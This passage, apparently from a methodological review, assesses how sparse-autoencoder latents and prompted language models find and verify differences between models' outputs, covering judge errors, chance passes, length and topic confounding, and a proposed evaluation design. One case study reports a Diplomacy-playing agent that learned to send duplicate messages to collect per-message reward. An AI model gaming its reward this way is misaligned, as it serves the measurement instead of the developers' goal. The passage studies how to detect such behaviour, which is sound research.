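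The judges did use the hypotheses consistently. Their agreement rose from barely above chance without a hypothesis (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement) to 0.61 with one. When all three judges given a hypothesis agreed, they were right 97 per cent of the time. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the hypotheses contain real information, but selecting excerpts that show the behaviour could also produce this agreement and accuracy, as explained earlier.

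The summariser's hypotheses may also have been tested on fewer pairs. One of them raised accuracy by 26.7 points, but its reported $p$-value is 0.65. With 50 pairs, a gain of that size would have a $p$-value of at most about 0.09 under McNemar's test. Fewer pairs could explain the difference, as could a correction for multiple tests. With fewer pairs, a hypothesis can fail the test even if it helps as much as one that passes.

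Finally, the instructions for writing the hypotheses differed. The model that described meta-features had to make each description "specific enough that a monitor could use it" to tell early excerpts from late ones. It wrote three to five sentences and quoted typical words and phrases. The summariser only had to describe each behaviour concisely. The meta-feature descriptions were in effect written for the sorting task, so part of their advantage may come from the wording. A fairer comparison would have the same model rewrite the summariser's hypotheses in the same way.

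### What grouping latents adds

Grouping single latents into meta-features doubled the pass rate, from 45 to 90 per cent, and raised the share of helpful ratings from 63 to 85 per cent. Meta-features leave out latents with low ratings for interest, but this filter is not the main cause of the higher pass rate. When Yan and colleagues applied the same filter to single latents, their pass rate rose but stayed below that of meta-features. Meta-features built without the filter passed about as often as those built with it.

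The remaining possible explanations are the grouping and the new description. A group can cover several signs of one habit, such as royal titles and references to an empire, while a single latent covers only one. But the more detailed instructions for writing the description could also have helped, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Rewriting the labels of single latents with those instructions would show how much the grouping adds. The volunteers saw no single latents, so there is no evidence on whether grouping helps people with the sorting task.

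Using more SAEs made little difference. When the researchers combined latents from several layers, model sizes and versions of the transcripts, 94 per cent of the meta-features passed.

### Giving the hypotheses to an untrained agent

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Yan and colleagues gave ten hypotheses to an untrained Qwen agent playing France, along with three example messages for each behaviour. The agent's mean score was 43.65 (standard deviation 8.06), compared with 38.20 (standard deviation 2.24) for the same model without the hypotheses and examples. They report this gain of 5.45 points as 14.2 per cent.

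They describe 20 games, ten in each condition, and report $t = 2.91$ and $p = 0.006$. With $n$ games per condition, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{(8.06^2 + 2.24^2)/n}}$$

This gives 2.91 for $n = 20$ but 2.06 for $n = 10$, where the $p$-value is about 0.054. A version of the test that allows for unequal spread in the scores gives a $p$-value of about 0.07. So either the researchers played 20 games in each condition, or the result narrowly misses the usual threshold. Twenty per condition is plausible, because Duffy and colleagues use 20 games per model in their standard benchmark.

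The percentage depends on how the score is calculated. Duffy and colleagues add the year that a player survives to, the number of supply centres it holds and a bonus for winning early. If Yan and colleagues used this score and stopped at 1925, as the benchmark does, an agent that survived to the end would get 25 points for surviving. The baseline agent would then have held about 13 centres, so a gain of 5.45 points would be large.

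Even a real gain would not show that the SAE had discovered good strategy. Duffy and colleagues improved a smaller model's record as France from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10 by instructing it to attack and stop holding its position. The ten behaviours include military threats, ultimatums and bold opening moves, so they may have worked in much the same way. Two of them, a focus on attacking Germany and calculated risk-taking, closely match hypotheses from the summariser, although Yan and colleagues attribute all ten to meta-features. Yan and colleagues did not test general advice to be aggressive as a control, and the example messages could also have helped.

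### Latents as an early warning

In two case studies, the researchers used the activity of latents directly, without asking anyone to apply a written hypothesis. The first compared the successful training run with the failed one. Rewards in the two runs were similar until batch 9, but a latent associated with the command that ends a phase of the game began to differ between them at batch 6, because only the successful agent had learned to use the command. From batch 6 on, a classifier using 20 latents distinguished games from the two runs with an AUC above 0.8.

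This could have prevented three wasted batches of training, but the researchers chose the latents after they knew how both runs had ended. With only two runs, it is also unclear whether the same latents would predict another failure.

The second case began with a latent for duplicate messages, which became more common late in training. The agent earned a small reward for each message, so repeating messages increased its total reward. While investigating, the researchers found that the agent had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Text searches confirmed both trends without an LLM judge. A developer could have tracked the duplicates or the missing command with a short script from the start, but only if she had already known to count them.

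## Whether judges, confounding and chance explain the differences

A survival rate can mislead in three ways. A false hypothesis can pass by chance, the judge can misread the texts, or a difference can be real but due to something that is not part of the hypothesis, such as response length. These problems affect every method, though not equally.

### Chance and the one-point threshold

Suppose that two models each ask a clarifying question in 20 per cent of their responses in the long run, so there is no real difference. With 1,000 independent responses from each model, the standard error of the observed difference is

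$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{1000}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. The one-point threshold that Jiang and colleagues use is only 0.56 standard errors above zero, so the false hypothesis that Model A asks more often would pass about 29 per cent of the time. With 2,000 responses per model, as in their programming comparisons, it would pass about 21 per cent of the time. Rare behaviours are safer. At a frequency of 2 per cent and 1,000 responses per model, the figure is about 5 per cent. Two models' responses to the same prompt also tend to be alike, which lowers all these figures somewhat.

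A false hypothesis is much less likely to pass when the target must beat the highest of nine other models. If all ten have the same long-run frequency, the target will score highest 10 per cent of the time. Requiring it to lead by more than a point reduces that chance to about 2.4 per cent. The chance is this low only when several competitors have frequencies close to the target's. If one has the same frequency and the rest are far below, the chance returns to 29 per cent.

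Verification rates from two-model comparisons are therefore less informative. Of the 10 clustering hypotheses about LLaVA-Next and Vicuna, 4 passed. If all ten had been false and concerned behaviours with a frequency of 20 per cent, about three would have passed on average, and four or more would have passed about a third of the time. Chance passes also make methods look more alike. If 80 per cent of one method's hypotheses are true and 50 per cent of another's, and every true one passes, their verification rates will be about 86 and 65 per cent, which reduces a 30-point gap to 21. This could hide a small advantage for either method, but not a large one.

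These figures apply to a hypothesis chosen without looking at the data. Each method picks hypotheses because they seem to fit the responses, and the judge then rereads the same responses, so the true figures are higher. The SAE method is especially prone to this bias because it puts latents that differ by chance near the top of its list, but comparing the target with nine other models greatly reduces it. Of 10,000 latents that are each active in 20 per cent of every model's responses, about four would show the target more than three points ahead by chance, compared with about 470 in a two-model comparison. This may be another reason the SAE had its best verification rates in the larger comparisons.

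Raising the threshold to a three-point difference would eliminate 4 of the SAE's 25 passing hypotheses and 5 of the summarising baseline's 32, about the same share of each.

The acceptance check that Kempf and colleagues use is even easier to pass by chance. A hypothesis about a non-existent difference should pass about half the time, because the verdicts are as likely to support its direction as to contradict it. If their SAE method did produce 40 hypotheses for Gemma, about 20 would be expected to pass by chance alone, and 15 passed.

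### How precise the rates are

Chance passes matter much less in studies with a significance test. At the threshold of 0.0025 that Movva and colleagues use, 60 false hypotheses would produce 0.15 passes on average, so luck of this kind cannot explain 45. The remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of hypotheses. These are 95 per cent Wilson intervals, which work reasonably well for small samples:

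| Result | Survival rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs on labelled datasets (45 of 60) | 75% | 63–84% |
| NLParam, the best baseline on those datasets (24 of 60) | 40% | 29–53% |
| Meta-features in the Diplomacy study (26 of 29) | 90% | 74–96% |
| Single latents in the Diplomacy study (9 of 20) | 45% | 26–66% |
| Summariser in the Diplomacy study (3 of 14) | 21% | 8–48% |

The intervals for HypotheSAEs and NLParam do not overlap, and neither do those for meta-features and the summariser. The intervals for single latents and the summariser overlap widely.

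All five intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every hypothesis as an independent trial. The 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs come from three datasets, and the 20 for each dataset share one regression. HypotheSAEs led NLParam on all three datasets, by 10, 4 and 7 hypotheses, and a paired t-test that counts each dataset as one observation gives a $p$-value of about 0.056. Three datasets are too few to show how often that lead would recur on others. The Diplomacy hypotheses all describe one training run, so their intervals don't measure how well meta-features would do on another run.

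### Testing thousands of latents at once

An SAE proposes thousands of candidates, which makes chance findings likely but also easier to control. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives an example with about 10,000 latents, of which 100 respond to an experimental treatment. Even if testing each latent at the 5 per cent level found all 100, it would also find about 495 of the 9,900 unaffected latents, so about 83 per cent of the discoveries would be false.

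The Bonferroni correction would remove most of these, but it is strict because it limits the probability of even one false discovery. Carlson instead limits the probability of $k$ or more. With $k = 5$ and a 5 per cent limit, an analyst can be fairly confident that at most four discoveries are false. The method estimates from the data how the latents vary together, then sets the threshold by simulating the $k$-th largest test statistic that chance would produce. The guarantee holds for large samples and small $k$, even when there are far more latents than texts.

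Carlson applied this to written answers from three published survey experiments, using an SAE for a Gemma model:

| What the treatment group saw | Answers | Latents tested | Discoveries, limiting any false ones | Discoveries, limiting five or more false ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| A news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
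| A tweet that gave a reason for a controversial opinion | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |

In the news experiment, the guarantee implies that at least 13 of the 17 discoveries are probably real, a survival rate of at least 76 per cent. The test needed no held-out set because the SAE learned its latents from other texts, independently of the survey answers.

This correction doesn't work for prompting. A language model that reads a thousand pairs of responses and lists ten differences has passed over an unknown number of others, so the number of tests to correct for is unknown. Its hypotheses therefore have to be tested on new data. The same is partly true of HypotheSAEs, because it learns its latents from the texts under study.

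The guarantee covers latents but not their labels, the sentences that describe them. One of the three strict discoveries in the news experiment was a latent for "a" or "an" before the word "result". In another experiment, where some professionals could use ChatGPT to write an email, three separate discoveries reflected the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". Carlson tests each label by having a language model use it to predict which held-out texts activate the latent, and treats an accuracy above 75 per cent as good. This threshold is weak for rare latents, because if a latent is active in 5 per cent of texts, a label that matches nothing is still 95 per cent accurate.

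### When the judge is wrong

Kempf and colleagues found inconsistent judging when they investigated why neither method had detected Gemma's assumption that its user is a woman. Two responses about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women". Gemini 2.5 Flash classified one as assuming a female user and the other as making a neutral remark about local culture. It was also inconsistent about advice not to walk alone in the dark. On English prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the assumption more often in the original model, while Gemini 3 Flash found it more often in the fine-tuned one. The behaviour was rare in both models, so changing a few verdicts could reverse the result.

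An implied assumption is unusually hard to judge, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better on tables. A text search found a table in 13.9 per cent of the preview's responses, and Gemini found a difference in table use in a similar share of held-out pairs, 11.4 per cent.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 social-science tasks, such as identifying humour or political ideology. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts with human labels and again with the models' labels. About 31 per cent of the conclusions were wrong even with the best models, and about half were wrong with the smaller ones. The 31 per cent figure gives equal weight to false findings and to real differences that were missed or reversed.

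The risk varied from 5 per cent for humour to over 65 per cent for ideology and the framing of issues, with some models. It approached 70 per cent for hypotheses with $p$-values near 0.05. Part of that risk is unavoidable, because a tiny change in the labels can move a borderline result across the significance threshold. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the models probably had an easier task than usual. But the models they tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and newer judges may do better.

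Missed differences were more common than false ones. To see why, let $s$ be the share of responses with a property that the judge marks correctly, and $c$ the share without it that the judge marks correctly. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true frequencies in the two sets of responses, then

$$\text{observed difference} = (s + c - 1)(p_A - p_B)$$

If the judge is equally accurate on both models' responses, its errors only add noise and shrink real effects. With $s = 0.8$ and $c = 0.9$, a true difference of 20 points becomes 14, and a true difference of zero stays at zero.

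If the judge is less accurate on one model's responses than on the other's, it can create a false difference between them. Suppose that both models hedge in 20 per cent of responses, but the judge wrongly labels 5 per cent of A's other responses and 10 per cent of B's as hedging. B will appear to hedge 4 percentage points more often. The same error would recur on new prompts, so a held-out test would confirm the false difference.

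Formatting could cause errors of this kind. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of responses with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, and asked which was better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge that Kempf and colleagues use, favoured Markdown over plain prose by 72 percentage points and longer responses over shorter ones by 24 points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred Markdown only 57 per cent of the time on average. The order of the responses hardly affected any of the five judges.

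Soumik tested judges' preferences, and a judge that prefers Markdown may still identify hedging accurately. The preference is most likely to bias verdicts on hypotheses that involve quality, such as "gives clearer explanations", when one model uses more formatting. Prompting tends to produce broader hypotheses, so this bias could cause some of them to pass wrongly, or to fail wrongly if they favor the model that uses less formatting.

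The difficulty of the judgement favours SAEs more consistently. If $s + c - 1$ is 0.95 for a claim about tables and 0.5 for one about overconfidence, equally large true differences will look almost twice as large for tables. To detect the difference in overconfidence as reliably as an error-free judge, the judge would need roughly four times as many texts. Kempf and colleagues add to the problem by instructing the judge to apply four tie-breakers before answering "neither", so it will often pick a response on weak evidence. For a vague hypothesis, these extra verdicts raise the frequency and pull the accuracy towards 50 per cent.

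Using the same model to propose and judge hypotheses can instead favour prompting. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed the differences for the prompting method and later judged the hypotheses. If it tends to misclassify numbered steps as careful reasoning, it will propose a difference in careful reasoning and then confirm it. It also worded the SAE's hypotheses, but the SAE determined which differences they described. Such errors could account for part of the prompting method's higher acceptance rate.

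Hypotheses do not always pass when the same model proposes and judges them. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, and Movva and colleagues used the same model to judge them, but only 20 of 60 passed. Yan and colleagues reduced the problem of shared models in their Diplomacy study by combining judges from three companies.

### Length and topic

Even a perfect judge can confirm a hypothesis that is misleading about what differs. Suppose Kempf and colleagues' original Qwen model and its much terser fine-tuned version give examples at the same rate per token. The hypothesis that the original model's responses contain examples more often would pass every test on new prompts, even though the responses differ only in length.

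Something similar may have happened with Gemma. One SAE hypothesis was that the original model gives more structured explanations, with clearer transitions and section headers. It applied to 86.8 per cent of held-out pairs with 97.9 per cent accuracy. The figures for the prompting hypothesis about shorter responses are almost the same, which suggests both may largely reflect length. Max-pooling makes SAEs particularly prone to this confounding, while prompting can identify the difference in length directly. An analyst can check for it by comparing responses of similar length, or by cutting them all to the same length before tagging them.

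Topic is a serious confounder in labelled datasets, but less so in model diffing, where both models answer the same prompts. Xu and colleagues cite the finding that mentions of national parks predict a politician's party. Parks are not a partisan subject, but some states have much more public land than others.

They address this with *covariates*, which are known attributes of a text, such as its topic or date, that the researcher wants to hold constant. Their main method changes only how HypotheSAEs selects latents. It divides the texts into groups by covariate, then subtracts the group average from each text's label and from each latent's value:

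$$\tilde{y}_i = y_i - \bar{y}_{g(i)}, \qquad \tilde{z}_{ij} = z_{ij} - \bar{z}_{g(i)j}$$

Here $g(i)$ is the group that text $i$ belongs to, and $j$ is the latent. The Lasso then runs on these adjusted values, with extra weight for texts in small groups so that large groups don't dominate.

For example, suppose that 200 speeches are procedural and 80 per cent of them are by Republicans, while 800 are about policy and 45 per cent of them are by Republicans. A latent for "unanimous consent" is active in half of each party's procedural speeches and in no others. Overall, Republicans give 80 per cent of the speeches where the latent is active and 49 per cent of the rest, so the ordinary Lasso might select it. Among procedural speeches, Republicans give 80 per cent whether or not the latent is active, so after the subtraction it no longer predicts party.

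This method assumes that a difference has the same direction in every group. If one party used a phrase more before 2011 and the other used it more afterwards, the two differences could cancel out. For such cases, Xu and colleagues add the product of each latent and each covariate to the regression, so a latent can have a different effect in each group.

They tested both methods on the collections of congressional bills described earlier, with planted differences in social policy, and on another version in which the differences reversed direction in 2011. These are the F1 scores for recovering them:

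| Method | Social policy as common as other topics | Less common | Rare | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lasso on SAE latents | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Subtracting group averages, with reweighting | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Adding products of latents and covariates | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Prompting with covariates | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Language model shown examples of each planted difference | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

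Each method works well only in the situation it was designed for, so the researcher has to know whether a reversal is likely. Telling a prompted language model the topic of each text did not produce a similar gain. SAEs have an advantage here because their fixed set of latents lets the researcher adjust for a covariate before choosing candidates. Researchers can also adjust for covariates when testing hypotheses from any method, but this cannot recover a hypothesis that the method never produced.

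There is less evidence from real data. Xu and colleagues compared the ordinary Lasso with the reweighted method on congressional speeches and on transcripts of mathematics lessons. For each dataset, two specialists rated the helpfulness of the hypotheses from 1 to 5. Those found only by the reweighted method averaged 3.10 and those found only by the ordinary Lasso averaged 2.50, but there were just five hypotheses in each group.

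The reweighted method can remove only the confounders that a researcher names, so others may remain in the lesson data. The outcome there was how well teachers dealt with students' mistakes, and the covariate was how much time they spent managing behaviour. The ordinary Lasso produced the hypothesis that some teachers use more language to enforce compliance, which is simply behaviour management. The reweighted method produced a more useful one, that some teachers have students explain concepts to one another. It also produced one about long discussions of units of weight, which may only reflect the lesson's topic.

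### A comparison that would separate the method from the test

A better experiment would give every method the same responses and take the same number of hypotheses from each, such as its 15 best for each of ten pairs of models. If the hypotheses were independent, 150 per method would be enough to detect a difference between survival rates of 60 and 75 per cent about four times in five. Hypotheses about the same two models are not fully independent, so adding pairs would be better than taking more hypotheses from each pair. One language model should reword all the hypotheses in the same style, without adding detail.

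The test should use a fresh set of prompts and at least two judges from companies whose models did not propose any of the hypotheses. The researchers should fix the judges and their instructions in advance, because Baumann and colleagues found that, for 94 per cent of hypotheses with no real effect, at least one of their combinations of model and prompt produced a significant result. Reporting each result with and without an adjustment for length would show which hypotheses depend on the adjustment.

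Some of the pairs should contain planted differences, created by giving one copy of a model a hidden instruction. The differences should range from formatting to broad behaviour, and from common to rare. These pairs would show how many real differences each method misses, which survival rates cannot show. Another pair should be two sets of responses from the same model, so that any hypothesized difference between them is false.

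*Decoy hypotheses* would measure how easily the test passes false statements. The researchers could take hypotheses that the methods wrote for other pairs of models, remove any that also fit the pair under test, and mix the rest in with the real ones. The decoys should be as abstract as the real hypotheses, because a judge may reject a false claim about tables more easily than a false claim about tone. If a share $r$ of the real hypotheses and a share $d$ of the decoys pass, and the test passes every true hypothesis, the share that are true is about

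$$\frac{r - d}{1 - d}$$

If 70 per cent of real hypotheses and 20 per cent of decoys passed, about 62 per cent of the real ones would be true. Carlson suggests a related check for experiments, which is to randomly assign texts to the treatment and control groups and count how many discoveries still appear.

Finally, people who don't know which method produced each hypothesis or which model wrote each response should label about 100 responses for each of a random sample of hypotheses and decoys. This would be too few to confirm small differences, but enough to estimate how often the judges are wrong about concrete and abstract claims, and whether they make more errors on one model's responses. Pope and colleagues report that automated generation and testing cost nine cents per hypothesis. At that rate, 300 hypotheses would cost about $27, so most of the budget could go to the human labels.
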